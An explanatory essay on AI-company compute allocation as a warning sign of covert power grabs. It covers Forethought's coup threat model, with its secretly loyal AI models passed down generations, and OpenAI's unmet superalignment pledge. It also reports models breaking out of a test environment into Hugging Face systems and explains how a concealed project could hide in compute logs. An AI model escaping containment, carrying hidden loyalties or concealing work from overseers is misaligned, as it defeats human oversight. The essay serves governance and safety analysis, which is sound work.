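# Compute allocations at AI companies that diverge from stated priorities as a warning sign

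## Why would anyone look at compute for signs of a hidden agenda?

Compute is the processing capacity, supplied by specialised chips, that AI companies use to train and run their models. Each company has a limited amount and has to divide it among building the next model, serving customers, safety research and whatever else its leaders want done. This division, called the compute allocation, does not always match the company's stated priorities. A company may tell its staff that safety matters greatly but give safety research very few chips, or its chips may be running work that nobody can match to a stated purpose. Staff who notice either kind of divergence may wonder whether their leaders are hiding something. The most serious possibility is a covert power grab, in which a company's leaders secretly try to use its AI to gain power they have no legitimate claim to.

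### Chips, hours and fleets

Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so a meaningful total requires converting the different chips to a standard one, commonly Nvidia's H100. A company's fleet is all the compute it owns or rents at a given time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's fleet came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running around the clock, that many chips would provide about 41 million GPU-hours a day.

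AI companies use compute for training, which produces or alters a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one, as when a chatbot answers a question. Inference is external when it serves customers and internal when the company runs the model for its own purposes, such as writing code or testing a new system. Research compute covers experiments, training and the internal inference that supports them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for regular public reports on compute, gives an invented example of how a company might divide all its compute: 64 percent for research that makes models more capable, 21 percent for customers, 4 percent for classifiers that look for misuse, 4 percent for research with little effect on capabilities, and 7 percent idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

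No company can expand its supply of AI chips quickly, and other buyers want the same chips. Epoch AI reports tight supply in 2026 and an increase of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of another from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

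Scarcity also forces choices inside the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company splits a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Giving more compute to safety therefore means reducing services to customers or delaying better models. In a real company, people who lose compute hours they wanted have a reason to ask where those hours went.

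When a company's computing power is growing quickly, the compute a new project takes from other work is much easier to overlook. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a new project can run on chips that arrive next month. Other teams could have used those chips, but none of them has to give up anything it already has.

### The fear of AI-enabled coups

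Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the political worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They argue that AI would bring three new risk factors once it surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

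One risk is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that people who try to centralise power today need many others to help them, and have to give those helpers justifications they can accept. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the helpers and follow instructions with far fewer qualms. Inside an AI company, the start might look ordinary. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to obey any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical constraints, and management answers that these would harm productivity. The resulting system would comply with unethical but legal requests, which Forethought thinks could include tampering with its own successor.

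That tampering is the second factor. It gives a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. A chief executive could direct the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until descendants of the first compromised system were at work in government and the armed forces. Forethought judged in April 2025 that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model undetected would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. Automating AI research would remove much of that obstacle.

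The third factor, exclusive access, directly involves compute. A few people might be able to use far stronger AI than anyone else, perhaps because executives demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to models that their employees have only limited access to. Forethought adds that senior figures have significant influence over how compute is allocated and may be able to direct more of it to their own projects. More inference compute can make the same model considerably more capable, since it can work longer on a problem or try many more approaches. Someone with far more compute could therefore get better results than others who have the same access to the model.

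Forethought illustrates this with invented scenarios, and says the three factors depend on AI much more advanced than that of early 2025. The closest to direct evidence it cites are experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) share the concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They observe that companies run their most advanced systems internally first, and warn that power could accumulate there undetected. They want companies to tell cleared staff and government agencies what their internal systems can do, how they performed in evaluations and which safety measures apply.

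Forethought recommends transparency about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, so that other people can notice illegitimate behaviour and act against it. Ideally the public would have this information. Where publishing it would endanger national security or trade secrets, Forethought would still share it with a significant number of employees, and with officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, and have independent auditors check its accuracy. It also suggests that more people should sign off on projects that need a lot of compute, and that these projects should be reviewed more deeply, because large projects carry a greater risk of producing a secret loyalty that others cannot detect, or a powerful model without guardrails.

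These recommendations concern openness. Forethought does not claim that a mismatch between a company's compute allocation and its stated priorities would reveal a plot, so treating such a mismatch as a warning sign requires a further argument.

### The argument from scarcity

A chief executive can tell the staff that safety comes first without giving anything up. Compute is expensive, and an hour of it that goes to one project is unavailable to every other. When leaders allocate it, they show what they are willing to give up and for what. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference: choices that require people to give something up are better evidence of what they want than what they say they want.

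Compute can also be counted, unlike attention or sincerity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the few properties of AI development that can be verified today or in the near future. If leaders control the allocation, and it is both expensive and measurable, then an observer can plausibly learn more about their priorities from it than from their speeches.

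Compute allocations are limited evidence of a hidden agenda, though. A count of GPU-hours measures the amount of work but not its purpose. A training run that builds a secret loyalty into a model could use the same chips for the same number of hours as one that doesn't. Comparing compute use with stated priorities is also fair only for activities that need a lot of compute. A company might care a great deal about legal compliance or a line of theoretical research while using almost no compute for either. And a project has to be fairly large to stand out in a fleet of a million or more chips.

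A compute allocation that diverges from a company's stated priorities can serve as a warning only if someone outside the leadership can see it. The public has seen very little of this information so far. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies, and proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

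Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives two conditions for knowing how a company uses its compute. The compute an observer can see must be doing what the company claims, and there must be no other compute that the observer can't see. Lifland is writing about auditors who would enforce a slowdown of AI development, but the same conditions apply to an employee looking at an internal dashboard. A label on the dashboard may be false, or the dashboard may leave out a group of machines. An employee who can rule out neither problem knows only how the company has recorded its compute use.

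Human researchers book chips, wait for them and complain when another team gets more, so they are well placed to notice an odd allocation. Forethought expects AI systems to take over much of the researchers' work, which could leave senior leaders as the only people with access to the most advanced models. If that happens, fewer people will be placed to notice an odd allocation just as a covert power grab becomes more feasible.

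### Shortfall and unexplained use

If a member of staff finds a divergence, what it might mean depends on which of two forms it takes. In a shortfall, a declared priority gets less compute than the company stated. The standard example involves OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to superalignment, research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In an unexplained use, compute goes to work that staff cannot match to any declared purpose. For example, several thousand chips might run for two months under a code name no team recognises.

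Made-up figures for one company show how far its compute use can diverge from its stated priorities. The first column of numbers is what the company tells its staff, and the other two are possible records of how it used its compute.

| Share of the fleet | Declared | Record with a shortfall | Record with an unexplained use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Capability research | 40% | 45% | 40% |
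| Safety research | 8% | 3% | 8% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| No declared purpose | 0% | 0% | 3% |

In the record with a shortfall, five points have moved from safety research to capability research, and the use of every chip is known. The obvious explanation is that the leaders were weakly committed to their own figure and wanted faster progress more. Staff may well be angry and may trust the next promise less, but the figures give them no reason to suspect a secret project.

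In the record with an unexplained use, safety research gets all the compute the company promised, so an employee who checked only whether the leaders had kept their word would find nothing wrong. But 3 percent of the fleet, which was supposed to be idle, is doing undisclosed work. In a fleet of a million chips, that is 30,000 chips. The work may be harmless, but it could also be a concealed project, meaning AI work whose existence or purpose leaders hide from most staff and from the board. The unexplained use is therefore more relevant than the shortfall to anyone worried about a covert power grab, even though the shortfall breaks a promise and the unexplained use may not. A shortfall becomes relevant in the same way only if the missing hours don't appear under any other declared purpose.

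An unexplained use of compute is also much harder to establish than a shortfall. An employee can identify a shortfall by comparing the company's stated figure with one total. To identify an unexplained use, the employee needs an account of the whole fleet and enough knowledge of the company's projects to tell that a block of work belongs to none of them. This would be harder in practice than the table suggests, because leaders with something to hide would be unlikely to list it under "no declared purpose". They would more likely record it as capability research, which already takes 40 percent of the fleet, so another three points could go largely unnoticed.

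## What happened to the 20 percent of compute OpenAI promised for superalignment?

OpenAI made the promise on July 5, 2023. Ten months later it disbanded the team that had expected to receive the compute, and people who had worked with the team told reporters that the team had received only a small fraction of the announced amount. OpenAI responded that the promise still stood and had never been meant for one team. Who is right depends partly on what "20 percent" meant, which the announcement left unclear.

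### The pledge

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post announcing a new research team. The company wrote that AI much smarter than humans could arrive within the decade and that it had no way of controlling such a system. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

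The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it at very large scale. It first needed a way to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge. It also needed ways to search the system for bad behaviour, and a test of the whole procedure, in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them. All of this takes compute, and OpenAI expected running the system at scale to take "vast amounts" of it.

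OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the same post, in slightly different words. At the top, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI did not state in the post how much compute it had secured, define "secured" or give a schedule.

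OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, but readers tended to remember a simpler and larger promise. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Without the words "to date", the promise suggests a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire up to 2027.

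### Refused requests

The fullest account of what happened next is Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (*Fortune*, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team's share of the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far below 20 percent. They said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between those reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

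In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The same source said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 percent, so its members could not work out how much compute they should have had in any given quarter and knew only that they had much less than they had expected. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

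Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever stepped down from the board and never came back to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Five sources said the problems got worse after this crisis. With Sutskever gone, the team had nobody influential enough to secure its share of compute. One source disputed this and said the problems had been there from the beginning.

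If the five are right, the shortfall resulted at least partly from a fight among OpenAI's leaders that the team's most powerful defender lost. If the sixth is right, OpenAI was already failing to deliver the compute when its chief scientist ran the team and sat on the board. Both could be true, since a team that starts out short of compute can later get even less. But the sixth account makes it harder to blame the shortfall on the crisis, and suggests that the company may never have made a serious plan to keep its promise.

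### The team breaks up

Sutskever and Leike both left in the middle of May 2024. In a series of posts on X on May 17, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", part of which Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

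OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It presented the change as a way to bring the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that reasoning seriously, but thought critics had good grounds to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach to safety centred on testing models in development, with less weight on theoretical work for future ones.

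Kahn's report followed on May 21, under a headline that said OpenAI had never delivered the compute. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his requests for comment. His sources declined to be named because they feared losing their jobs, or losing their shares in OpenAI under its exit agreements.

The anonymous sources were close to a team that had just lost a dispute, so they had reason to portray OpenAI unfavourably. Leike, however, complained about compute under his own name, although he gave no figure. The sources also agreed on the main point but disagreed about the timing, which makes it less likely that they were repeating a prepared story. This is fairly good evidence that the team got much less compute than it had been led to expect. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the team was not the only possible recipient and the four-year period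 had not ended.

### OpenAI's answer

In a letter dated July 22 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage safety research was actually getting. Their restatement of the promise left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

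Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company said it would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one specific team. Altman repeated the point on X the next day. In his post, which NDTV reproduced, he described a commitment of at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company" and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

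OpenAI was right that the superalignment team need not have received the full 20 percent, since the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts across the entire company" is a much wider category. The announcement described work on the safety of existing products, and on risks such as misuse and bias, as existing work that the new team's work would add to. A company could use a great deal of compute to make its current chatbot behave well without doing anything about systems smarter than people.

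OpenAI also did not explain in its reply why the requests had been refused. The senators had invited the company to describe its steps, so if other teams had been using the promised compute to study superintelligence alignment, it could have named them or given a total. Even on the most literal reading of the promise, which let OpenAI put off using most of the compute until 2027, the company had not given its main team for the problem the compute or a date for receiving it.

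### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

For almost two years after Kahn's report, the only public estimate was "far less than 20 percent." In April 2026, the *New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes more detail from the investigation. The figure, a share of the company's compute, came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to the investigation, when Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the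 commitment had never been realistic.

If that account of the conversation is accurate, it supports the one source who told Kahn that the trouble went back to the start. It also suggests that OpenAI may have made the promise partly to keep staff who cared about the problem. The promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI could have wanted to retain staff and still intended to provide the compute, but a senior executive who thought the number unrealistic would have had little reason to protect it when other teams wanted the same chips.

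The four people may include some of those who had spoken to Kahn two years earlier, so the second report is not necessarily independent of the first. It is also unclear whether the 1 to 2 percent figure covers the team's whole existence or only part of it, and whether the four were counting chips or processing power. If they were counting chips, the age of the hardware makes the shortfall worse. For example, if each of the team's chips did a third of the work of an average chip elsewhere in the company, 2 percent of the chips would supply only about 0.7 percent of the processing power.

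OpenAI's comments in 2026 did not clarify the promise. Altman told the *New Yorker* that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning work to prevent AI from ending or permanently disempowering humanity, a representative seemed confused and said that this was "not, like, a thing". One representative's confusion is weak evidence of how OpenAI was allocating its compute. Still, the stated purpose of the superalignment pledge was to prevent that danger, and the pledge had more than a year left.

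Thezvi accuses OpenAI and Altman of massively breaking a valuable promise and trying to make people forget it. Whether they broke it outright depends on how the promised 20 percent is calculated.

### How much was 20 percent?

Kahn's source described three things the pledge could have meant. OpenAI might provide 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year for a total of 20, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. In each case the percentage applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so it became a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the total grew.

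If OpenAI's stock of compute was 1 unit in July 2023 and tripled every year, it would reach 3 in July 2024, 9 in July 2025 and 27 in July 2026. A fifth of the original stock, 0.2 units, would fall from 20 percent of the total to 6.7 percent, 2.2 percent and 0.7 percent on those dates. The table shows the same calculation for the other interpretations, including the one that many readers had in mind, a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time.

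| What OpenAI provides each year | Share of fleet, July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's reported growth is close to a tripling each year. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), measured the company's compute by the electrical power it draws: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Processing capacity grew faster, roughly fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more work for the same power. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 compute falls to 5 percent of the total after one year, 1.3 percent after two and 0.3 percent after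 three. For the rest of the pledge's term, Epoch AI uses an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, power would grow about 2.5 times a year from 2025.

The reported 1 to 2 percent is easiest to compare with the pledge in numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, about halfway through the team's existence. The team's reported share of that would be about 1,000 to 2,000. If the fleet was already tripling each year, it had been about 60,000 in July. On those assumptions, a fifth of the July stock was 12,000 H100-equivalents, and the team had between a twelfth and a sixth of that. If OpenAI meant 5 percent a year, the team should have had about 3,000, and it had between one and two thirds of that. Only the back-loaded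 version of the pledge is consistent with the reported share, since 1 or 2 percent of the July stock was 600 to 1,200 H100-equivalents, which is roughly what the team reportedly had or somewhat less.

These numbers are rough because Epoch AI's fleet estimates are uncertain and nobody outside OpenAI knows the July 2023 total. They also count only the superalignment team's compute, so any compute other teams spent on the same problem would narrow the gap. But the team was OpenAI's main effort on the problem, and modest errors in the estimates would not close the gap between 12,000 chips and 2,000.

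Providing most of the compute late could have made sense. The team's own plan called for the most compute at the end, once it had an automated researcher to run, and giving a new team of about 25 people a fifth of the company's chips on the first day might have wasted many of them. But nobody told the team that this was the schedule, so it couldn't plan around a reserve for later years. It was asking for chips to use at the time, and its managers were refusing those requests.

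The promise would be larger if "secured" covered compute that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received, as well as the fleet it was running in July 2023. Friar wrote in 2026 that obtaining compute on this scale requires commitments made years in advance. If the contracts already covered everything OpenAI would run a year later, the base would be 3 instead of 1, and a fifth of it would equal 20 percent of the fleet in July 2024, 6.7 percent in July 2025 and 2.2 percent in July 2026. Counting contracted compute would increase the shortfall under every interpretation that uses the 2023 stock.

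OpenAI also gains by waiting. The pledge runs until July 2027, and four annual allocations of 0.2 add up to 0.8. In the table's final year the fleet is 27, so OpenAI could supply all of it that year with about 3 percent of its compute. Under the 5-percent version, 0.7 percent would be enough. OpenAI would then have supplied the pledged total, but the research would have gone without the compute for three of the four years in which OpenAI had hoped to solve the problem.

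The promise is even easier to keep if Altman's "safety efforts" include misuse classifiers. The 12,000 H100-equivalents that made up 20 percent of OpenAI's 2023 stock equal only 0.7 percent of the 1.7 million it had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI spent 4 percent of that larger fleet on classifiers, like the hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's proposal, they would use about 70,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times the amount promised. OpenAI could therefore exceed 20 percent of its 2023 stock by screening its customers' conversations, without doing any research on superintelligence.

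An employee who saw 2 percent of OpenAI's compute going to superalignment would therefore need to know the date before drawing any conclusion. In autumn 2023, 2 percent would have been far below a fifth of the original stock. In summer 2026, in the tripling example, it would have been almost three times that fifth.

### Where the missing compute probably went

Members of the team learned about the shortfall when they asked for chips and didn't get them. They could compare their share with the promised 20 percent, even if nobody had told them how to calculate it. The public could not see the team's share. It first heard of the problem in May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned, and did not get an estimate of the shortfall's size until April 2026.

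The team also had a limited view, since researchers who are refused chips may not find out who gets them. The team inferred that the better hardware went to profitable work. OpenAI disputes this, but the inference is plausible. Friar writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers directly tracked its available compute from 2023 to 2025, and that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Chips given to superalignment could therefore have earned money elsewhere in the company, which relied on a single compute provider when it made the pledge.

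According to Leike's public complaint and the sources' accounts to Kahn, OpenAI's leaders made a large promise, perhaps partly to keep researchers from leaving, and then preferred other uses for the compute. That is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's next promise about safety. But none of these accounts describes chips running work that nobody could explain, and they are not evidence that anyone was planning to seize power.

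The case offers some evidence against a plot to seize power with AI. Leaders with that aim would need systems that reliably obeyed them, and the superalignment team was trying to develop methods for making very capable AI follow human intentions. Such leaders might still have wanted to break up the team because its researchers were likely to notice and object. But they would have had a strong reason to continue the research elsewhere, under people they trusted, and no source reports that OpenAI did so.

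## How do AI companies divide and record their compute?

An AI company first secures computing capacity, usually by renting it, and then divides it between research and customers. Research teams get budgets, software assigns their jobs to machines, and the company keeps some record of what ran. Public accounts describe the contracts in detail and OpenAI's budgets in outline, but outsiders have to infer most of the later steps. Even with complete records, two people could calculate very different figures for safety's share of compute, depending on which total they divide by, how they compare old chips with new ones, and which work they count as safety.

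### Renting the capacity

Cloud companies own virtually all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to larger technology companies, which typically allocate compute to them.

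This step is the best documented because companies announce many of their supply contracts and have to describe the large ones to investors. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to a multiyear deal with the chipmaker AMD for roughly six gigawatts of computing power, about three times what OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of that year. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing put its future computing bill at up to $750 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists $111 billion of this for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, along with up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating.

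These sums cover several years, and much of the capacity does not exist yet. Leaders can only allocate machines that are already running, so a contract is a poor guide to how much compute a research team could have had in a given month.

### Research or customers

AI companies divide their compute mainly between research and serving customers. The most detailed public estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the company's research compute that year at about $5 billion. Only about $500 million of that, or 9.6 percent, went to final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases. The rest went to experiments, basic research, models that OpenAI never released and synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models.

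The cost of serving customers can be estimated by subtracting the earlier figure from OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute in 2024, which Epoch AI cites as a reported $6.8 billion. If the two figures cover the same machines, about $1.8 billion, or 26 percent, remains for customers and any other uses. Anthropic reportedly spent the same total on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI believes that most of it went to research and training.

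Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI combined those disclosures with its own estimates of what their released models cost to train, and found that final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, without which it falls to 12.2 percent. Even so, both companies spent most of their research compute on something other than a finished product, so a large job that never leads to a release is quite ordinary.

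Newer figures mostly give totals without a split. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman testified OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Because spending is growing so fast, OpenAI's 2024 split may no longer hold. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation, but for 2025 outsiders relied on press reports. Epoch AI built its breakdown of Anthropic's spending partly from leaked projections and could not separate staff costs from other expenses.

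### Team budgets and flex requests

Research teams compete for the remaining compute. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that OpenAI's "most intense internal conversations" are about how to allocate it.

The clearest public example is still OpenAI's system of quarterly budgets, which Kahn described in reporting the superalignment dispute. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra GPU capacity, called "flex" compute. Outsiders can only infer whether OpenAI still works this way and whether its competitors do. Any company with many teams and scarce chips needs some procedure for dividing the chips, but not necessarily a quarterly one.

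A system like this produces at least three numbers for the same team: the budget, the budget plus any flex compute, and the amount the team used. Suppose a safety team has a quarterly budget of 10 million GPU-hours, receives another 2 million in flex compute, and uses 9 million because a large experiment fails early. Its managers could truthfully report any of the three numbers. An employee comparing the company's promise of 10 million with a usage record of 9 million would find a 10 percent shortfall, even though nobody had withheld any compute.

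The opposite case is more relevant to a concealed project. If senior managers can approve extra compute between budget meetings, the quarterly budget will not show everything they have approved. An employee would also need to see the record of flex grants, and it is unclear from Kahn's account who at OpenAI could.

### From a job to a log entry

Researchers on large computing clusters generally submit jobs to a program called a scheduler, which chooses the machines to run them on. Each job specifies the code to run and the number of chips it needs. The scheduler checks the job against the team's limits, queues it, and starts it when enough chips are free. It may also interrupt less urgent work to make room. This is general practice, and how closely each AI company follows it is an inference.

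OpenAI has disclosed a little about how it controls individual jobs. In July 2026, some of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads to new, more secure systems first.

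To do this, OpenAI almost certainly needed a list of its research workloads showing which models each one used and whether it counted as safety work. The post does not describe such a list or mention who could read it. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

The most detailed public source on what a good log entry contains is a proposal by Dean and Larsen, who want each company to keep a database that accounts for every GPU-hour it uses. An entry for a research job would name the job's owner, the type of chip and the time window, and point to the code and datasets. One of their invented entries describes a researcher's training job that uses 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, a recent Nvidia chip. An entry for inference would record the model, the amount of text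 it processed, the account that sent the request, and whether the output was later used in training, since a conversation with a customer can become research material.

The proposal accounts for AI systems that start jobs themselves. Each research entry would identify any agent that launched the job and any further jobs or agents that the job launched. Without those links, a large project could appear in the log as thousands of small, apparently unrelated jobs, and the listed owner might not know about most of them.

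None of these fields records what the compute was used for. Reviewers have to work this out from the code, the data and the owner's team, and Dean and Larsen expect companies to use both AI and human reviewers. Reviewers would have less evidence for some inference, because the log would contain no transcript where the company has agreed not to retain the conversation. The companies must already have some records, or Anthropic could not have measured its own allocation. They have not publicly disclosed how closely those records resemble the proposed database.

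### A share of what?

A company with a fleet of 900,000 H100-equivalents might use 300,000 for research and the rest for customers, misuse filters and spare capacity. If 36,000 of the research H100-equivalents go to safety research, safety gets 4 percent of the fleet, or 12 percent of research compute.

Both figures are correct, but they use different totals. Safety research gets 4 percent of the compute used for everything the company does, including selling its products, and 12 percent of the compute used for research. If the chief executive told the staff that safety gets 12 percent, an employee who knew only the fleet total would calculate 4 percent and could suspect a broken promise. A project's share looks even larger when the total is smaller. For example, a safety project with 9,000 H100-equivalents has 1 percent of the fleet, 3 percent of research compute and 25 percent of the safety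 budget.

The choice of total also affects comparisons over time. If the company doubled its capacity for customers from 600,000 to 1.2 million chips and left research unchanged, safety's share of the fleet would fall from 4 percent to 2.4 percent. Safety researchers would still have the same number of chips and 12 percent of research compute.

Even a developer's total compute depends on whether one counts the compute that cloud providers use to run its models for their own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models this way, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only 20 percent of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment, so it counts this compute for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It estimates that counting or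 excluding it could change a developer's total by around 10 to 25 percent.

If the example company's partners ran another 225,000 H100-equivalents for its models, counting them would reduce safety's share of the fleet from 4 percent to 3.2 percent. A good reason to leave them out when judging the company's priorities is that it may be unable to move those machines to research. A similar problem arises at Google DeepMind, because Epoch AI is unsure how its compute is split between Google's ordinary business and frontier AI.

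### Counting old and new chips

The figures in the example are in H100-equivalents. Counting chips without converting them would give different results. Epoch AI converts chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI, each can theoretically perform per second. By this measure, a GB200 is worth 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 is worth about two thirds of one. At the GB200 rate, the 96,000 GPU-hours in Dean and Larsen's invented entry would count as about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours.

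If the safety researchers in the example had 36,000 actual H100s while everyone else in the company used GB200s, the other 864,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 341,500 chips. By chip count, safety research would have 9.5 percent of the fleet instead of 4 percent, and 26 percent of the research chips instead of 12 percent. A company that gave its safety staff old hardware could therefore make their share look more than twice as large by reporting chip counts without converting them to H100-equivalents.

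Converting compute to a standard chip can still misstate a team's share, because a chip's advantage depends on the task. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold when measured by an index of how well the chips run AI agents. The newer chips' advantage is evidently larger for running agents than for 8-bit operations. If the safety researchers spent most of their time running agents on older H100s, the 4 percent figure would overstate their share.

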